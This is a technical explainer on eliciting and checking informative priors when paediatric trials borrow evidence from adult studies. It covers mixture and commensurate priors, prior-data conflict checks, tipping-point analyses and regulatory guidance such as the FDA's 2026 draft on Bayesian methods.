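A meta-epidemiological prior describes the effects that trials in a field usually find. Glynn, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2023), in *Constructing Relative Effect Priors for Research Prioritization and Trial Design*, built such priors from 743 trials with almost 300,000 patients. The last column below shows how often a new treatment would have a true effect of −0.40 or better, calculated from the means and standard deviations of these priors.

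| Field | Mean log ratio | Standard deviation | Chance of −0.40 or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, against placebo or no treatment | −0.115 | 0.241 | 12% |
| Circulatory disease | −0.046 | 0.470 | 23% |
| Mental health | +0.120 | 0.381 | 9% |
| Field not in the data | −0.147 | 0.641 | 35% |

An effect of −0.40 would be good but not extraordinary. A prior centred on −1.5 (an odds ratio of 0.22) would fall among the best 2 per cent even in the last row and would need a strong justification. The comparison somewhat understates the plausibility of large effects for drugs that have already worked in adults, since they are not a random sample of new treatments.

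It also gives no information about the shift, because the trials do not compare adults with children. Nearly 88 per cent of the comparisons come from cancer trials, and the newest trials date from 2009. Glynn and colleagues suggest showing experts these distributions before they answer, or adding them to the pool as if they came from another expert. Multiplying the two priors would count the same trials twice if the experts already had them in mind.

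A vague prior is not a neutral alternative. When Glynn and colleagues estimated the value of a proposed bladder cancer trial, they got $3.8 billion with a vague prior and $2.1 billion with the meta-epidemiological prior. Under the vague prior, every yearly recurrence rate from 0 to 100 per cent was about equally likely.

### What happens if the shift is wrong

The analyst should next work out how the planned analysis would perform if the experts were wrong. The table shows this for the worked example, with the adult effect taken as exactly −0.50. The analysis shows a benefit if the 95 per cent interval lies entirely below zero. The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, and the table gives it as a multiple of its value for the children's trial alone.

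| True shift | True effect in children | Trial alone shows benefit | With the prior | Interval with the prior contains the truth | Relative mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | −0.60 | 52% | 97% | 98% | 0.31 |
| +0.10 (as elicited) | −0.40 | 27% | 89% | nearly 100% | 0.07 |
| +0.30 | −0.20 | 10% | 71% | 98% | 0.31 |
| +0.50 | 0 | 2.5% | 46% | 54% | 1.03 |

If the expert is roughly right, the prior more than triples the power, which is the chance of detecting a real benefit. If the drug does nothing in children, the analysis wrongly shows a benefit 46 per cent of the time (the type I error rate). The expert gives a shift of +0.50 less than a 1 per cent chance, but experts' ranges are often too narrow.

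Borrowing with a fixed prior is equivalent to relaxing the threshold for showing a benefit. The children's trial would need a result below −0.59 to show a benefit by itself, but only below −0.03 with the prior. Moving the threshold to −0.03 without a prior would give the same power and the same error rate. Fauvel and colleagues found a similar result in simulations of six pairs of source and target populations. They compared each borrowing method with an ordinary test of the target data that had the same type I error rate, and in 93.6 per cent of comparisons the power differed by less than one percentage point. The extra power is worth having only if there are good outside reasons to believe the prior.

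Their simulations covered 56 combinations of method and setting, with target trials ranging from one-sixth of the source study's size to its full size. All the methods assumed a shift of zero. The figures below are medians across designs and settings. The ranges of type I error come from varying how strongly each method borrows.

| Method | Type I error | Relative error, same effect as source | Half the effect | No effect | Interval contains the truth, no effect |
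|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commensurate prior | 3–21% | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 94% |
| Mixture prior | 3–96% | 0.27 | 0.76 | 1.35 | 88% |
| Power prior, fixed exponent | 3–96% | 0.20 | 0.66 | 1.78 | 55% |
| Pool unless a test finds a difference | 4–38% | 0.59 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 78% |
| Full pooling | 96% | 0.08 | 0.72 | 2.66 | 4% |

Fauvel and colleagues conclude that commensurate priors, with a suitable distribution for the scale parameter, offer the best balance. Part of the reason is that theirs borrowed little. In one design with 117 patients per arm, the typical commensurate prior was worth at most 24 patients per arm, compared with 134 for the typical mixture prior. One of their safest settings gives the precision between populations a median of about 3.4, or a standard deviation of 0.54 on the log odds ratio scale. The expert's standard deviation of 0.15 is a precision of 44, and a commensurate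 prior that narrow would be much less safe.

A short formula shows how wrong a fixed prior can be before it does more harm than good. Let W be the weight on the prior, σ the target trial's standard error and D the distance between the true effect and the centre of the prior. The estimate has a bias of W × D and a variance of (1 − W)²σ², so its mean squared error is lower than the trial's own as long as

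**D < σ√((2 − W)/W).**

With W = 0.73, the limit is 1.3 standard errors, or 0.39 on the log odds ratio scale. Fauvel and colleagues found limits between 1.0 and 1.6 standard errors for most methods, including those that adapt to the data, and a limit of 2.2 for commensurate priors.

### When the data disagree with the prior

Once the target results are in, the analyst can measure prior-data conflict by calculating how surprising they would be if the prior were right. In the worked example, the result of −0.20 is 0.57 predictive standard deviations from −0.40. A result at least that far away would occur 57 per cent of the time, so there is no sign of conflict.

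Suppose the children's trial had instead given an estimate of +0.40, suggesting harm. That is 0.80, or 2.3 predictive standard deviations, from the centre of the prior. Under the prior, a distance at least this large would occur only 2 per cent of the time. The table shows the results of combining this estimate with different priors. The mixture priors combine the expert's prior with a vague component centred on zero.

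| Prior | Weight on the expert's prior after the trial | Estimate for children |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | +0.40 (−0.19 to +0.99) |
| Expert's prior, fixed | 100% | −0.19 (−0.49 to +0.12) |
| Mixture, weight 0.5, vague SD 1 | 19% | +0.26 (−0.38 to +0.90) |
| Mixture, weight 0.5, vague SD 10 | 68% | 0.00 (−0.47 to +0.83) |
| Mixture, weight 0.1, vague SD 10 | 19% | +0.29 (−0.38 to +0.96) |

The fixed prior turns a result that suggests harm into an estimate of modest benefit. The posterior interval is as narrow as when the prior and the trial agreed, because the standard deviation of a normal posterior does not depend on the result. The mixtures give wider intervals, which better represent the uncertainty when the prior and the trial disagree.

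A conflict between the prior and the target result does not show which is wrong. The result may be due to chance or a badly run trial, or the experts may have misjudged the shift. The analyst should report the prior, the target result and the combined result separately, and review the reasons the experts recorded.

### How fast a mixture stops borrowing

The two mixtures with a weight of 0.5 differ only in the width of the vague component. When the vague component is very wide, the odds on the expert's prior after the trial are approximately

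**prior odds × R × exp(−z²/2),**

where z is the distance between the result and the centre of the prior, in predictive standard deviations. R is the vague component's predictive standard deviation divided by that of the expert's prior. A vague standard deviation of 10 gives an R of 29, and a standard deviation of 1 gives about 3. Widening the vague component therefore delays the point at which borrowing stops, and lowering the initial weight brings it forward again.

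| Trial result | Weight 0.5, SD 1 | Weight 0.5, SD 10 | Weight 0.1, SD 10 | Standardised, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | 76% | 97% | 76% | 50% |
| 0 | 61% | 94% | 62% | 34% |
| +0.20 | 41% | 87% | 42% | 19% |
| +0.40 | 19% | 68% | 19% | 7% |
| +0.60 | 6% | 33% | 5% | 2% |

Ratta and colleagues studied this trade-off in a trial with 150 treated patients and 50 controls, plus earlier data worth 100 controls. They compared seven pairs of weight and width that had the same product of prior odds and R. All seven raised the power from 60 to 80 per cent when the old and new controls agreed. Over the plausible range of conflict, the maximum type I error was about 17 per cent for every pair, against a nominal 5 per cent. The pairs differed only when the conflict was implausibly large. The type I error was then 99 per cent with a weight of 0.5 and the narrowest vague component, and 6 per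 cent with a weight of 0.11 and the widest.

They recommend fixing a very wide vague component and asking clinicians what result would make them think the earlier data equally likely to be relevant or irrelevant. The analyst then calculates the weight from their answer. If the expert in the worked example answered +0.20, the weight would be 0.13 if the vague component had a standard deviation of 10. It would be 0.55 if the vague component had a standard deviation of 1 and was centred on −0.40, as they advise. Their printed formula multiplies by R where it should divide, and would give 0.99 instead of 0.13. The numbers in their example match the corrected formula.

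This question is easier to answer than a direct request for a weight, but the answer depends on the size of the trial. A result of +0.20 from 100 children per arm may be bad luck, whereas the same result from 1,000 per arm would be hard to dismiss. The expert has to know the planned size, and the analyst should recalculate the weight if that size changes.

The last column of the table shows the standardised method from Wang and colleagues' *Standardized Dynamic Borrowing*, which caps the weight at its starting value. With normal distributions, the odds after the trial are the initial odds multiplied by exp(−z²/2). The method has no vague component, so nobody has to defend a centre or width for one.

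### Why a small trial may not reveal conflict

Of the 184 Bayesian methods in Wang and colleagues' review of extrapolation, 164 adapt the borrowing to the agreement between source and target data. Elicitation still matters with these methods, because the data from a small trial often can't correct a bad prior.

Suppose the drug in the worked example has no effect in children. The conflict check gives a warning at the usual 5 per cent level only if the trial's result is above +0.29 or below −1.09. With a standard error of 0.30, that happens 17 per cent of the time. If the trial were four times as large, the check would give a warning about 35 per cent of the time. If children had half the predicted benefit, the check on the original trial would give a warning only 5 per cent of the time.

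The mixture prior has the same weakness. If the drug is useless, the expert's prior is wrong and the most typical result is zero. The table shows that a result of zero raises the weight on that prior from 50 to 61 per cent when the vague standard deviation is 1. The standardised method would reduce the weight, but only to 34 per cent.

Fauvel and colleagues make the same point about their limits of 1.0 to 1.6 standard errors, because the target trial alone can hardly detect a difference of that size. Even if the source effect were known exactly, a standard test would detect a difference of 1.5 standard errors only about a third of the time. Adaptive borrowing helps protect against gross errors, such as expecting a benefit from a drug that harms children. When the error in the shift is moderate, the result still depends on how well the experts judged the shift.

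### Rerunning the analysis and finding the tipping point

The analyst should also repeat the analysis with each expert's own values, since a pooled prior can hide how much the conclusion depends on one person. Here are four possible experts, with the actual result of −0.20 in children:

| Expert's shift | Estimate for children |
|---|---|
| 0.00 (0.10) | −0.45 (−0.70 to −0.19) |
| +0.10 (0.15) | −0.35 (−0.65 to −0.04) |
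| +0.25 (0.15) | −0.24 (−0.54 to +0.07) |
| +0.10 (0.30) | −0.29 (−0.72 to +0.13) |

The first two would conclude that the drug works in children, and the others would not. A tipping-point analysis finds where the conclusion changes, whether or not any expert gave that value. For each between-population standard deviation, this is the largest shift at which the interval still excludes zero:

| Between-population standard deviation | Largest shift that still shows a benefit |
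|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.29 |
| 0.10 | +0.24 |
| 0.15 | +0.16 |
| 0.20 | +0.06 |
| 0.25 | −0.05 |

The elicited shift of +0.10 is uncomfortably close to the limit of +0.16. The difference is about one more bad outcome per 100 treated children, which no expert could rule out. If the shift stays at +0.10, the conclusion changes once the standard deviation passes 0.18. These numbers let readers decide whether the evidence is strong enough without accepting one exact prior.

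Mixture weights also have tipping points, which depend on the vague component. In the worked example, the initial weight on the expert's prior must be at least 0.88 to show a benefit if the vague component's standard deviation is 1, but only 0.43 if it is 10.

### Can the prior decide the outcome?

Weber, Hemmings and Koch argue in *How to use prior knowledge and still give new data a chance?* that assumptions about the variation between studies can settle a regulatory question regardless of the target data. Their main example is a planned trial of a drug to prevent rejection of transplanted kidneys, with 53 children per arm. Three adult trials gave a combined log odds ratio for treatment failure of −0.035 (−0.28 to +0.21), well below the non-inferiority margin of 0.43. Weber and colleagues suppose that treatment fails in 22 children on the new drug and 16 on standard care, which gives a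 log odds ratio of 0.50.

This result is on the wrong side of the non-inferiority margin, but fully pooling it with the adult trials still shows non-inferiority. The usual test for differences between studies detects none (p = 0.58). In the paper's Bayesian analyses, the conclusion depended on the prior for the variation between studies, and one or two studies can't correct that prior.

Based on the published figures, under full pooling and with the same standard error, the odds ratio in children would have to reach about 15 before the combined analysis failed to show non-inferiority. A trial with practically no chance of changing the answer exposes children to research for little purpose.

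One reply is that full pooling and a separate analysis of the children also make assumptions about how the populations differ, and elicitation at least puts the assumption in terms that clinicians can dispute. In the kidney example, the conclusion changes when the between-population standard deviation reaches about 0.16. At that value, the odds ratios in adults and children would differ by more than a factor of 1.37 one time in twenty. Specialists can say before the trial starts whether that is too much or too little.

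This does not fully answer the objection, because the experts' number would still determine the outcome. Weber, Hemmings and Koch also show how hard such judgements are. Two trials of omeprazole for indigestion had almost identical protocols but log odds ratios of 0.74 and 0.14. An expert asked beforehand would probably have allowed for much less variation.

The paper's remedy is to assess the children's results separately before combining them, and to plan a trial large enough to detect or exclude important differences from adults. Elicitation is compatible with both. At the planning stage, the analyst can calculate which target results would overturn the conclusion and judge whether the trial could plausibly produce one. In the first worked example, any result above −0.03 would overturn it, so the new data have a real chance of doing so.

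### What regulators and health agencies expect

In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance titled *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). It covers trials in which a Bayesian analysis supports the main conclusion about a drug's safety or effectiveness. The guidance is not binding, and companies may propose other approaches that satisfy the law. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), it fulfils a commitment made when Congress renewed the fees that companies pay for drug reviews.

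Ji (2026) summarises the central demands in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*. Companies should state in advance what counts as success, justify the prior (especially when they borrow outside information), calculate how the design would perform, and make the computations clear enough for the agency to review. The draft also has separate sections on measuring the prior's influence and on sensitivity analyses. The checks above would supply much of this material.

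The FDA accepts informative priors built from adult trials for studies in children when some extrapolation is justified, and calls it critical to consider whether the adult evidence is relevant. It cites supporting analyses for two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin. The reviewers recognised that type 2 diabetes progresses differently in children but judged the underlying disease similar enough to justify borrowing. Their reasoning was clinical, which suggests that a company relying on an elicited shift should submit the experts' reasons as well as their numbers.

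The FDA version of ICH E11A, the international guideline on paediatric extrapolation, dates from December 2024. Wang and colleagues explain in their review that, under the ICH guidelines, companies must justify the relevance of the source population to the target in the factors that affect the disease and the response to treatment. If companies can establish similarity, existing data may reduce the need for new studies in children. Fauvel and colleagues add that E11A includes recommendations on Bayesian design and analysis, and mentions the advantages of using individual patient data from the source population where companies can obtain them.

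Health technology agencies, by contrast, often have to judge a treatment's value even when the evidence is poor. In its 2022 manual, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence allows expert judgement where data are lacking and prefers structured elicitation to informal opinion.
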